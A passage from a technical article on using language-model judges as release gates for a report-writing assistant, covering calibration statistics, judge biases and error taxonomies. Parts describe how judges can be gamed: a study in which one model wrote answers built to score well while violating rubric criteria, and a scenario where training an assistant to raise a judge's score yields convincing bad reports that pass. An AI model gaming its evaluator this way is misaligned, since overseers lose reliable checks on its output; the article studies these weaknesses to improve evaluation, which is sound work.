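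Developers can collect anchored labels unintentionally. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for research agents that asks a person to accept or change its decision whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but the resulting labels would make a bad calibration set because the person starts from the guard's decision and never reviews mistakes the guard made with confidence above the threshold.

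Testing a judge on the same reports used to tune it also inflates agreement. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had three experts score 120 reports by Alibaba's Qwen research agent. The researchers revised the judge's prompts by hand until its scores came close to the experts' averages, then reported the fit on the same 120 reports. The average difference was 0.72 points for quality and 0.31 for redundancy, both on scales from 0 to 4, and 0.29 for factual support on a scale two points wide.

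Some of that fit is luck. If 20 prompts would each agree with experts on 70% of reports in the long run, and their errors were independent, the best of them would typically show about 78% agreement on a sample of 120 reports. Variants of one prompt make similar errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller, but finding out how much smaller requires fresh reports.

Fan and colleagues ran a second test with new reports. Different language models wrote three reports for each of the same 120 queries, experts ranked the three, and the judge's rankings matched the experts' in 61.11% of cases. No whole number of queries out of 120 gives that percentage, but 220 out of 360 does. The researchers may have compared the judge with each of the three experts separately, in which case guessing would score 17%, or counted each place in the ranking, in which case it would score 33%. The judge beat chance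 either way, though by much less if they counted places.

Discarding disputed cases can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, built a test of judges from 331 sets of two to four reports on the same question. LLM judges first ranked each set using detailed rubrics, and then three annotators with doctoral training ranked the reports. The annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers dropped the sets on which the annotators could not reach consensus and those on which the human and AI rankings completely disagreed. This made the labels cleaner, but a release gate also has to judge the difficult reports.

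The labels may also favour some judges. GPT-4.1, which had the highest accuracy on pairs at 92%, had helped score some of the reports at an early stage. Kimi K2 came second with 88%, and a model from the same family had helped filter the sets.

### Single scores and comparisons

Liu and colleagues used these sets to compare two ways of ranking reports. In one, a model read all the reports in a set together and ranked them. In the other, it scored each report alone, and the scores determined the ranking. Reading the reports together was more accurate by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. When it scored each report alone, the Qwen3 judge picked the better report in only 52.5% of pairs.

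Accuracy was close to chance partly because the test counts a tie as a wrong answer, and the models gave most reports a score of 80 or 85. If a third of the pairs tied and the judge ordered 79% of the others correctly, its measured accuracy would be 53%. The judge may therefore detect differences between reports that its scores are too coarse to show.

Coarse scores are a practical problem for a gate because a small change in the pass mark can reject many more reports. If 40 of the assistant's 200 reports scored exactly 80, raising the pass mark from 80 to 81 would increase the rejected share by 20 percentage points.

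Comparisons also have a weakness, because changing the order in which a model read the reports moved its accuracy by up to 7 points. The advantage of comparing was also measured with judges that did not have the detailed rubrics used to produce the labels. Liu and colleagues think single scores could work with detailed, verifiable criteria, and the high agreement on the Wikipedia items supports this view.

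### A taxonomy of judge errors

To find out why judges went wrong, Liu and colleagues read the explanations behind 52 wrong judgements by three models.

| Error | Judgements | What the judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric misalignment | 33 | Graded on qualities that the rubric does not reward |
| Knowledge gap | 4 | Treated a true fact as invented |
| Blindness to sourcing | 4 | Overlooked missing or fictional references |
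| Structure and length bias | 4 | Took headings, tables or length for depth |
| Other | 7 | Gave no explanation |

One knowledge gap concerned the Chinese film *Nezha 2*. Two reports correctly gave its takings in *yi*, a Chinese unit of 100 million. A judge read the unit as a billion, which turned about $2.1 billion into more than $21 billion, and called the figure fabricated in one report but did not object to it in the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge must know at least as much as the model it grades. Release gates often fail to meet this condition, because the candidate may be newer than the judge and can search for events that the judge has never encountered. The judge would then raise the most false alarms on accurate reports about recent events.

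A judge showed blindness to sourcing when it chose a report with no real references over one with 40. It praised the chosen report's specific details, such as a "60.82% power reduction", but noted that the citations might not be real. The judge showed structure bias when it preferred a report four times as long as its rival because of its diagrams, code and section headings, although the shorter report cited the official technical specification.

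The benchmark was a weak test for problems with length and structure, so the count of four cases out of 52 may understate them. Its designers tried to keep only reports within 10% of each other in length, so most sets gave a judge little chance to prefer the longer report. Real reports differ far more in length. In the comparison of commercial agents by Fan and colleagues, Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,200 tokens (pieces of words) and Gemini's about 9,200.

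The largest category also needs careful interpretation, because a "wrong" judgement there means only that the judge departed from the rubric. One question was about training small language models by reinforcement learning or by distillation from a larger model. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better. The report that won under the rubric did so, although it repeatedly cited the same two sources across its 21 references. All three judges preferred the other report, which cited 32 different sources and gave experimental results. They failed to follow the rubric, but a reader who wanted evidence might have agreed with them.

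Qwen3 made over 80% of the knowledge errors and DeepSeek-V3 made about 80% of the structure and length errors, so a panel of judges from different model families could correct many of these errors by majority vote. A panel would not fix departures from the rubric, which all three models made at about the same rate.

### Which raters checked the facts

Most of the raters in these studies graded how comprehensive, coherent and insightful a report was, but a report can be all three while citing sources that don't support it.

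| Study | What people judged | Human check of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Report quality | Yes, in a separate exercise on individual claims |
| Haque and colleagues | Four aspects of analysis and writing | Language models checked the citations |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether required content was present; breadth and depth | Not part of the item labels |
| Artiles and colleagues | Which of two reports was better | Not a separate task |
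| Fan and colleagues | Quality, redundancy and factual support | Yes, as a score for each report |
| Liu and colleagues | Ranking under a rubric | Not a separate task |

For the Wikipedia items, annotators were instructed to judge what was in the report without using outside knowledge. Adding ten invented claims to a report that covered every required item would not change its score.

Fan and colleagues asked experts to score whether sources supported the claims that cited them. In their later set of 100 Qwen reports, each report had about 117 pairs of a claim and a source. At that rate, 120 reports would contain roughly 14,000 pairs, and checking each for one minute would take more than 230 hours, so the experts probably did not open every source. The later ranking test used only the scores for quality and redundancy, so its 61% result does not measure factual support.

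Han and colleagues ran the most detailed check. They built a separate fact-checking tool instead of asking the judge for an impression. The tool extracts the claims from a report, links each one to a source and tests whether the source supports it. They compared these steps with expert labels. The version they adopted found 91% of the claims that experts had identified, and its verdicts on whether a source supported a claim scored 87 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missed cases and false ones.

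The tool can also check a sentence against a citation given earlier. In one example, a paragraph cites a source for the efficiency of a new kind of solar cell, and the tool checks the next sentence against the same source. A later sentence states that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane but has no source, so the tool classes it as unverifiable and does not test whether it is true. A verdict of "supported" means only that the cited page backs the claim, and the page may be wrong.

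An LLM judge can give a higher quality score to an agent whose claims are less often supported by sources. When the agents followed one research firm's report format, GPT-5 gave Gemini's agent the highest quality score of the four, 2.31 against 2.02 for OpenAI's. Yet according to the language models that Haque and colleagues used as fact checkers, sources supported 70% of the claims in Gemini's reports and 86% of those in OpenAI's. With a second firm's format, Gemini's agent again scored highest for quality, but sources supported only 45% of its claims, against 83% for OpenAI's. Most of the second gap came from links that the checkers could not verify, which is a less serious fault than a false claim. Still, a developer who chose between the two agents by quality score would have picked the one whose claims were less well supported.

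### Ranking systems and certifying a single report

Judges are better at ranking systems than at certifying a single report, largely because averaging reduces noise. The quality scores from Fan and colleagues' judge differed from the experts' by 0.72 points on average, even on the reports used for tuning. That is more than the 0.61 points between the best and worst of the four commercial agents they compared, whose average overall scores ranged from 2.93 to 3.54. If the judge's errors are independent and don't lean in one direction, averaging over 100 reports per agent would shrink the error to about 0.07, small enough to tell the best agent from the worst. But a single report scored 3.0 could easily deserve a score below a pass mark of 2.5.

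Averaging does not remove an error that always goes in the same direction. If a judge overrates every agent equally, the ranking is still correct, but a judge that overrates only some agents can rank them wrongly. In Fan and colleagues' results, Gemini's agent had the lowest overall score despite good marks on several individual qualities. They thought the judge might have penalised the agent's much longer reports.

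Rankings of a few reports are also less exact than a high correlation suggests. Huang and colleagues' correlation of 0.83 is an average over questions with six reports each. A judge that swapped first with second, third with fourth and fifth with sixth on every question would get almost exactly that correlation, but it would never identify the best report.

Some benchmark scores that look absolute are really comparisons. DeepResearch Bench, one of the two sources of reports for Liu and colleagues, has a judge grade each report alongside a reference report and computes

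score = 100 × S_report / (S_report + S_reference),

where S is the weighted total of points for comprehensiveness, insight, following the instructions and readability. Factual accuracy is not among the four. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, report a score of 53.08 for a research agent running on GPT-5, which means that its reports earned roughly 13% more points than the references. The score is useful for comparing agents, but no value of it corresponds to a report that a careful reader would accept.

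To use the judge as a release gate for the report-writing assistant, a developer needs to know its catch rate and false alarm rate. The main results of these studies are correlations, agreement rates and average differences, which don't provide either rate. The developer has to measure both on the assistant's own reports, with raters who open the sources.

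## From judge scores to a pass decision with known error

A developer can base a release decision on a judge that makes many mistakes if the developer knows how often it makes them. Suppose the judge for the report-writing assistant has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 reports from a version exactly at the 10% limit, 100 are unacceptable. The judge flags 70 of those and 45 of the 900 acceptable ones, or 11.5% of all the reports. So when this judge flags 11.5% of a version's reports, the version is at the limit.

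### Correcting the flagged share

The same count works for any version. If r is the true share of unacceptable reports and q is the share the judge flags, then on average

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × r.

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

r = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

If the judge flags 8% of a version's reports, the corrected share of bad reports is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.65, or about 4.6%. The raw share is too high because most of the flags are false alarms, and these outnumber the bad reports the judge misses. Above a true share of about 14%, the raw share would be too low because the missed reports would outnumber the false alarms.

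With a more lenient judge, the uncorrected share can be far too low. If the catch rate were 50% and the false alarm rate 1%, the judge would flag only 9.8% of reports from a version with 18% bad reports.

The correction also magnifies errors, because it divides by the difference between the two rates. With a difference of 0.65, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected share. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) mentions a difference of only 0.05 for judging whether code was correct. A one-point error would then become 20 points, making the corrected share useless.

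A corrected share below zero would pass any threshold, but it more likely means that the judge's error rates have changed than that the version is excellent. If the false alarm rate really is 5%, the flagged share should not fall much below 5%, even for a perfect version. A flagged share of 2%, for example, gives a corrected share of −4.6%.

### A threshold that allows for chance

The developer can only estimate the judge's error rates, because the calibration set is limited. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a statistical test that accounts for this uncertainty. The test assumes that the version's failure share is at or above the limit α, and the version passes only if the judge's results would be unlikely under that assumption. The developer chooses the acceptable risk, here 5%, of passing a version exactly at the limit.

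1. People and the judge both grade a calibration set, which gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
2. The developer converts the limit into a flagged share, q* = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.
3. The judge alone grades a large sample of the new version's reports.
4. The version passes if the flagged share in that sample is below the threshold c:

c = q* − 1.645 × √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk, and the three variances measure how far chance could have moved the result:

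- V₁ = q*(1 − q*) / n_J
- V₂ = α² × TPR(1 − TPR) / n_bad
- V₃ = (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR) / n_good

Here n_J is the number of reports that only the judge graded, and n_bad and n_good are the numbers of bad and good reports in the calibration set.

Suppose the calibration set for the report-writing assistant contains 80 bad reports and 320 good ones, and the judge flagged 56 of the bad reports and 16 of the good ones. The judge then grades 5,000 reports from the new version.

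| Variance | Source of uncertainty | Value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| V₁ | Which 5,000 reports the judge happened to grade | 0.000020 | 12% |
| V₂ | The catch rate, measured on 80 bad reports | 0.000026 | 16% |
| V₃ | The false alarm rate, measured on 320 good reports | 0.000120 | 72% |

The variances add up to about 0.000167, and the square root is 0.0129. The threshold is therefore 0.115 − 1.645 × 0.0129, or about 9.4%. The version passes if the judge flags fewer than 9.4% of its reports, which corresponds to a corrected share of 6.7%.

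The pass threshold is 6.7% rather than 10% to allow for uncertainty in the estimate, so some versions that meet the 10% limit will fail. A version with 3% bad reports would pass about 97% of the time, one with 5% about 81%, and one with 6.7% half the time. A version at the 10% limit would pass 5% of the time, and one with 12% bad reports less than 1%.

These figures use a normal approximation. Under the theorem of Feng and colleagues, the risk can exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. The approximation is reasonable with 80 bad reports but not with five.

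### Why more judging hardly helps

The calibration set accounts for 88% of the variance, so judging more reports soon stops helping. The next table varies only the sample sizes, with the judge's measured error rates and the ratio of bad to good calibration reports held fixed.

| Reports graded by people | Reports graded only by the judge | Flagged share must be below | Corrected share at that threshold |
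|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| 400 | 5,000 | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| 400 | Unlimited | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| 800 | 5,000 | 9.9% | 7.6% |
| Unlimited | 5,000 | 10.8% | 8.9% |

The version from the first section, with 16 flags in 200 reports (8%), would fail this test. Going from 200 judged reports to 5,000 raises the threshold substantially, but even an unlimited number would raise it by only another tenth of a point. The formula also assumes that the reports are independent. Writing 25 reports for each of the 200 test prompts would give 5,000 reports, but much less information than 5,000 reports on different questions.

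Adding more bad reports to the calibration set would not help much either. Most of the variance comes from the false alarm rate, because that rate applies to the good reports, which make up 90% or more of the total. For these error rates, the best split of 400 human-graded reports is about 76 bad and 324 good, which is almost exactly the split in the example.

The last row shows the threshold for a developer who knows the judge's error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call the distance between this ideal and any practical test the "Oracle Gap", and found it in all their experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. They suggest narrowing it by restricting the error rates to a plausible range, such as a catch rate of at least 80%. But the test no longer controls the risk of passing a bad version if the judge's true rate is outside that range.

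*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), takes the range from the calibration data instead. It estimates the failure share and both error rates together, choosing the values within that range that make all the observed labels most likely. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all outputs alike. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, but even a 30% reduction is no more than grading about 40% more outputs by hand would achieve.

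### When human labels alone do better

If the 400 human grades had been for random reports from the new version, they would support a better decision without the judge. At the same 5% risk, the version would pass if people rejected fewer than about 7.5% of the reports. A version with 5% bad reports would pass 99% of the time, compared with 81% under the test that uses the judge.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge is worth using. It helps only if

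(TPR − FPR)² > n_M × (V₂ + V₃) / (r(1 − r)),

where n_M is the total number of calibration reports. For a version with 5% bad reports, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 1.23, so the judge in the example falls well short. Even a judge that caught every bad report would fail the condition if its false alarm rate stayed at 5%. With the catch rate at 70%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1%. The condition also becomes harder to meet as versions improve, because a few false alarms can then outnumber the real failures.

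The comparison assumes that both methods need 400 new human grades, but a developer may hope to use one calibration set for many versions. With human labels alone, raters would have to grade 400 more reports for each version, which would take 160 to 240 hours at the pace of the voice-agent raters described earlier. Reusing the calibration set would avoid this repeated grading, which is probably the best practical argument for a judge-based gate.

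The 5% risk is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the developer has only one and reuses it for every version. If chance made the measured false alarm rate too high in that set, the threshold is too loose for every version tested with it. If the developer tests 20 versions at the limit, one would slip through on average, but few or none would with most calibration sets and many would with an unlucky one.

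### Using the judge to adjust a human estimate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the judge in a supporting role. People grade a random sample of the new version's reports, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate of the failure share is

h + λ × (q_large − q_small),

where h is the share people rejected, q_large and q_small are the shares the judge flagged in the large and small samples, and λ is a weight.

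Suppose people reject 24 of 400 reports, or 6.0%. The judge flags 9.0% of the same 400 but only 8.4% of 5,000 others, so the 400 were probably a little worse than the version's usual output. With λ = 1, the original form of the method, the estimated rejection rate falls by the full 0.6 percentage points to 5.4%. With λ = 0.4, it falls to about 5.8%.

The judge's bias cancels out because it affects both of the judge's shares equally. The developer doesn't need to know the judge's error rates in advance or assume that they match an earlier version's, but people have to grade reports from every new version.

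*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a formula for the weight that minimises the variance, and developers can estimate this weight from the data. For the example judge and a version with 5% bad reports, the best weight is about 0.38, which makes 400 human grades as informative as about 530 without the judge. A weight of 1 would increase the variance by 42% compared with ignoring the judge, because the judge makes mistakes on 6.25% of reports while only 5% are bad.

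Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that versions of PPI usually detected good models more often than their own test did, especially when the judge was poor. They defend their test as a diagnostic because a developer can use it to see which of the judge's error rates is causing the problem. A developer can get both benefits by using PPI for the decision and reporting the judge's error rates beside it.

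### Why a judge rarely halves the human labels

Better statistics cannot remove the need for human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased method of combining its verdicts with human labels can do better than using twice as many human labels alone. The system's accuracy is the share of its outputs that are acceptable, and the judge's is the share of its verdicts that are right, which the proof requires to be at least half. The limit holds however many outputs the judge grades.

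Suppose a version writes 50 bad reports in every 1,000, and the judge makes at least 50 mistakes across those 1,000 reports. Its mistakes are the bad reports it misses plus its false alarms. Each bad report it catches is one fewer miss, so the total can reach 50 only if there is at least one false alarm for every bad report caught. At least half of the judge's flags are therefore wrong. The example judge catches 35 of the 50 bad reports and raises about 48 false alarms.

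The potential saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Human labels become at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as informative, and for a judge that does better than chance

ρ² = (P − r)/(1 − r) × (TPR − q)/(1 − q),

where P is the share of flags that are correct. If P is at most one half, the first factor is at most one half. The second can't exceed 1, so ρ² is at most one half and the labels are worth at most twice as much. For the example judge, ρ² is 0.27 and the gain is at most a factor of 1.36.

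This limit applies to many release gates because most reports from a version ready to ship are acceptable. If 95% of reports are acceptable, a judge has to be right more than 95% of the time to avoid the limit, and the example judge is right 93.75% of the time. High agreement with human raters also doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If a judge and a human rater each reject 10% of reports, they would agree on 82% of reports by chance, and that level of agreement saves no human labels.

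Dorner and colleagues tested judges on multiple-choice questions and on comparisons of chat answers, and mostly measured gains below the limit of a factor of two. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat, and raised the factor slightly above two in one more case.

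*The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It estimated how often a system behaved appropriately, which included abstaining when the right documents were missing. Adding 5,000 judge-labelled cases to 200 human-labelled ones narrowed the 95% interval from 0.094 to 0.080, about as much as 75 more human labels would have. The average error of the estimate barely changed, from 0.0174 to 0.0170.

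A judge can do better when checking is much easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Checking whether a cited page contains a figure is easier than writing a research report, so a judge with access to the sources might reach that level on narrow questions. Given the agreement rates in the previous section, it is doubtful that a judge could do so when rating whole reports.

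### Calibrating scores and auditing each version

Reducing a judge's score to pass or fail discards information. Landesberg and Narayan's method, Causal Judge Evaluation, uses the full score. A trusted rater grades a small share of the outputs, and the developer fits a curve that converts each judge score into the trusted rater's expected grade. The curve can also account for answer length, because judges often give longer answers higher scores.

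The test used 4,961 prompts that people had submitted to Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chat models. Five systems answered each prompt. Three used the same Llama model and differed in random seed or slightly in prompt, one used a larger Llama model, and one had instructions to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which is about 16 times as expensive, was the trusted rater. The results therefore show how well a cheap model can stand in for a better one, but not how well either matches human raters.

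A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. Intervals computed from the uncorrected judge scores contained it in 0 of 50. They were narrow because there were many scores, but centred on the wrong value. After calibration, about 95% of the intervals that included the calibration curve's uncertainty contained the true value. When GPT-5 had graded 5% of 1,000 prompts, that uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the total variance, much like the calibration set in the report-writing example.

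The uncorrected scores still ranked pairs of systems correctly 91% of the time, compared with 94% after calibration, so the bias matters mainly for release gates that use a fixed score threshold.

Landesberg and Narayan fitted the curve on one system, then audited whether it held for the others. The audit uses 50 to 200 outputs per system, graded by the trusted rater, to test whether the average difference between actual and predicted grades is zero. Three systems passed. For the unhelpful system, the predicted grades were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method gave no absolute score. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065. A developer who uses the same model as judge and assistant should expect a similar bias and audit for it.

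Keeping the full score can make estimates far more precise. On 9,999 pairs of chat answers, the confidence intervals were ±0.015 with this method and about ±0.136 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. But the Rogan–Gladen correction did better when the share of positive cases differed between the calibration and test sets. With 30% or 70% positive cases in the calibration set and about 51% in the test set, its bias stayed below 0.007, while the other method was off by 0.14. Developers often add bad reports to a calibration set on purpose. When they do, they should use the Rogan–Gladen correction or weight the calibration reports to restore the natural proportions.

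### What zero errors among 111 bad cases can show

A judge that makes no mistakes of one kind during calibration can seem safer than it is. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, Shen (2026) studied cases where two programmers change the same lines of code and someone has to combine their edits. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each proposed resolution with the one the developers had chosen. For calibration, it graded 292 resolutions that older merge tools had produced and people had already labelled.

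| | Judge rejects | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People reject** | 111 | 0 | 111 |
| **People accept** | 64 | 117 | 181 |

The judge accepted 64.6% of the good resolutions and none of the bad ones, which is a catch rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 35%. Shen concludes that every acceptance by this judge is trustworthy.

The data support a weaker claim, that the judge is unlikely to miss more than about 2.7% of bad resolutions. If it missed a share m of them, the chance of seeing no misses in 111 would be (1 − m)¹¹¹, which falls to 5% when m is about 2.7%. A miss rate of 1% or 2% is entirely possible. The true bound is probably looser, because up to five tools had worked on the same conflict and their outputs are not independent.

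A measured catch rate of 100% also causes a problem in the threshold formula. TPR(1 − TPR) is then zero, so V₂ is zero and the formula treats the catch rate as known exactly. Feng and colleagues give an example in which their test certified a hate-speech classifier with a 41% error rate, although the limit was 30%. The reported rates imply a calibration set of 25 items with eight errors, all of which the judge caught. The measured false alarm rate was 53%, but the judge flagged only 45% of the large sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction would therefore have put the classifier's error rate at about −17%, a clear sign that the judge's estimated error rates were wrong. A developer can avoid treating the catch rate as certain by using the lower end of an exact confidence interval, which is about 97% for 111 errors caught out of 111 and 69% for eight out of eight.

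The merge-conflict judge later graded 132 resolutions written by language models. A simple program found that five of them were structurally invalid: three could not be parsed and two declared something twice. The judge had accepted four of the five. If its true miss rate were 2.7%, four misses in five would be almost impossible, so the catch rate measured on the older tools did not hold for these faults. Shen recommends leaving structural checks to ordinary code.

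### When the error rates change

Using an old calibration set for a new version assumes that the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate have stayed the same. Judge verdicts alone cannot confirm this, however many there are, because the share of outputs the judge flags depends on both rates and on the share of outputs that fail. This is also a strong assumption. Shen and colleagues state that in their method the human-labelled and judge-labelled outputs come from the same model.

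A judge's error rates can differ even between systems that do the same task. When von Däniken and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade answers from three models, it caught 68% of Qwen3.5's wrong answers but only 57% of Apertus's. It also marked 6% of Qwen3.5's correct answers and 12% of Apertus's as wrong. A developer who used the Qwen3.5 rates to correct the judge's results for Apertus would have estimated that about 60% of Apertus's answers were wrong, when the real share was about 70%.

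Error rates can also change because the new version is better. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks a system wrong whenever their answers differ. If every system under test correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, the judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, and the best system receives the lowest score. The knowledge gaps described earlier can have a similar effect on the scores of research reports, even though reports are not yes-or-no questions.

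Users face a greater risk when a new version's bad reports are harder to recognise. Suppose 15% of its reports are bad, but they read so well that the judge catches only 40% of them, and its false alarm rate falls to 3%. The judge flags 8.6% of all reports, below the 9.4% threshold, so the version passes. Correcting the flagged share with the old error rates gives an estimate of 5.5% bad reports, little more than a third of the true figure. Training an assistant to raise the judge's score can cause this kind of change. Allowing the judge to abstain adds another error rate to track, since it may abstain more often on some versions than on others.

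A fresh human check of 100 random reports from the new version can reveal a large shift. If the corrected share of 5.5% were right, raters would find 11 or more bad reports only about 2% of the time. If 15% were bad, they would find that many about 90% of the time. At the voice-agent raters' pace, the check would take one person 40 to 60 hours. The check is less useful near the limit, because a version with 10% bad reports would reach 11 only about 42% of the time. To tell such a version from one with 5.5%, the developer needs several hundred human grades, about as many as deciding without the judge would take.

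## Why a judge can credit completeness and confidence over accuracy

The report-writing assistant might describe a drug trial in one of three ways. It could write that the trial found 34% fewer relapses, with a link to the trial. It could write the same sentence, with the same link, but give the true figure, 14%. Or it could write that the trial found fewer relapses, but that the assistant could open only the abstract, which gives no percentage. A judge without access to the trial cannot tell which of the first two versions is true. If the rubric has a criterion such as "gives the size of the effect", the false version and the true one both meet it, and the third fails because it gives no figure.

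A judge can credit completeness and confidence over accuracy even when no one is trying to raise its score. It can tell whether a report mentions something by reading it once, but it needs a source, expertise or both to check whether a claim is true. Without these, it has to rely on visible signs such as length, headings, citations and an assured tone. These signs are somewhat informative, because careful writers tend to cover a topic fully and cite their sources, but a careless writer can produce them with almost no effort.

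### What a judge misses without evidence

Judges generally lean towards approval. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, describes tests in which 14 models correctly accepted more than 96% of valid items but were poor at catching invalid ones. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites research on the same tendency in which judges caught less than 25% of invalid items. A gate with a judge this lenient would pass many bad versions unless the developer corrected the flagged share as described earlier.

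Vague instructions make this worse. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, describe a rubric that asks for answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". A judge using it may reward a fluent answer that promises customers 60 days to return a purchase, when the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. To measure how often this happens, they had one model write answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model scored the answers, and a third, which didn't see the scores, decided whether each high-scoring answer was a real violation. Across rubrics from six sources, 30% to 52% of the attempts succeeded. Those rates may be too high, since human raters confirmed only about 73% of the violations the third model reported.

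High agreement between judges did not mean that a rubric was hard to game. Agreement between three judge models was among the highest (an alpha of 0.56) on the rubrics where 52% of attempts succeeded, and it was lowest (0.32) on the most resistant rubrics. Judges can agree because they all respond to the same visible sign.

A weak judge's verdict may hardly depend on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model write two replies to each of a set of medical conversations, one meant to meet a rubric criterion and one meant to violate it. Their judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, passed the first reply and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A classifier given the criterion but not the reply predicted the judge's verdict better than chance. Some of the replies may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, and a leading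 model would probably do much better. The test costs little, so a developer could run it on any judge.

### Testing for length, order, tone and authorship

The usual way to find a bias is to change one feature that should not matter, keep everything else fixed and see whether the verdict changes. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, ran such tests on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Most of the tests come from an earlier benchmark called CALM.

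| Feature tested | What the researchers change |
|---|---|
| Length | A language model pads one answer |
| Order | The two answers swap places |
| Tone | A language model rewrites one answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful |
| Authority | One answer gains an invented book reference, link or quotation |
| Popularity | The prompt gains a claim that 60% to 90% of people prefer one answer |
| Authorship | The names of a famous and a weaker model replace the neutral labels |
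| Reasoning | A language model breaks the better answer's reasoning but keeps its result |

The reasoning test works the other way round, because the judge should change its verdict when the reasoning no longer holds.

A judge may also change its verdict when given the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues therefore sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the changes that repetition alone produced. If a judge changes 3% of its verdicts on a repeat and 15% after padding, the padding accounts for 12 percentage points. They call an effect a bias only when the lower end of its 95% interval is above 5 points.

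Padding the worse answer reveals a judge that rewards length, but a judge that dislikes length would get more verdicts right on that test and look unbiased. To detect both biases, the researchers also padded the better answer, and they did the same with invented citations.

One study tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, a newer kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The five LLM judges from 2026 hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. All eight typed decision models did, and each was biased in three to eight of the twelve tests. Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was made emotional, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Both answers in that test reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, so a judge that marked it down for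 an angry tone was not choosing a false answer. But the verdict usually reversed even though the content had not changed. Developers may still be tempted to use typed decision models, because they cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also report smaller order effects among better LLM judges. They showed 21 judges pairs of chat answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B nevertheless gave almost identical verdicts when they repeated the task, so consistent verdicts don't show that a judge is unbiased.

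In the same tests, the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which Norman and colleagues contrast with the large length effects reported in 2023. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than a padding test, because longer answers may also differ in quality, and a plain correlation can't separate the two effects. The answers were also short replies from a chat benchmark. In one of the errors on research reports described earlier, a judge preferred a report four times as long as its rival because of its diagrams and headings.

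Lukassen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which invented references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges, so human raters and an LLM judge may make the same mistakes.

Self-preference is harder to test for, since a judge may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore compares the scores of nine LLM judges with expert ratings of the same answers, more than 5,000 in all. For example, if experts rate two models' answers equally and one of those models scores its own answers half a point higher than the other's, the half point is self-preference. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both overrated their own answers and those of other models from the same family.

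All the tests by Lukassen and colleagues compare two answers, but a gate usually scores reports one at a time. The developer of the report-writing assistant can adapt the method by padding the 200 test reports, or removing their headings, and having the judge grade them again. If padding alone lowers the share of reports rejected from 12% to 9%, a version of the assistant can pass the gate without its reports becoming more accurate.

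### Explanations, tools and Google's advice

Reading the judge's explanations is a poor substitute for these tests. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), two judges chose an answer more often when it was labeled "New", but their explanations often gave reasonable-sounding comments on quality without mentioning the label.

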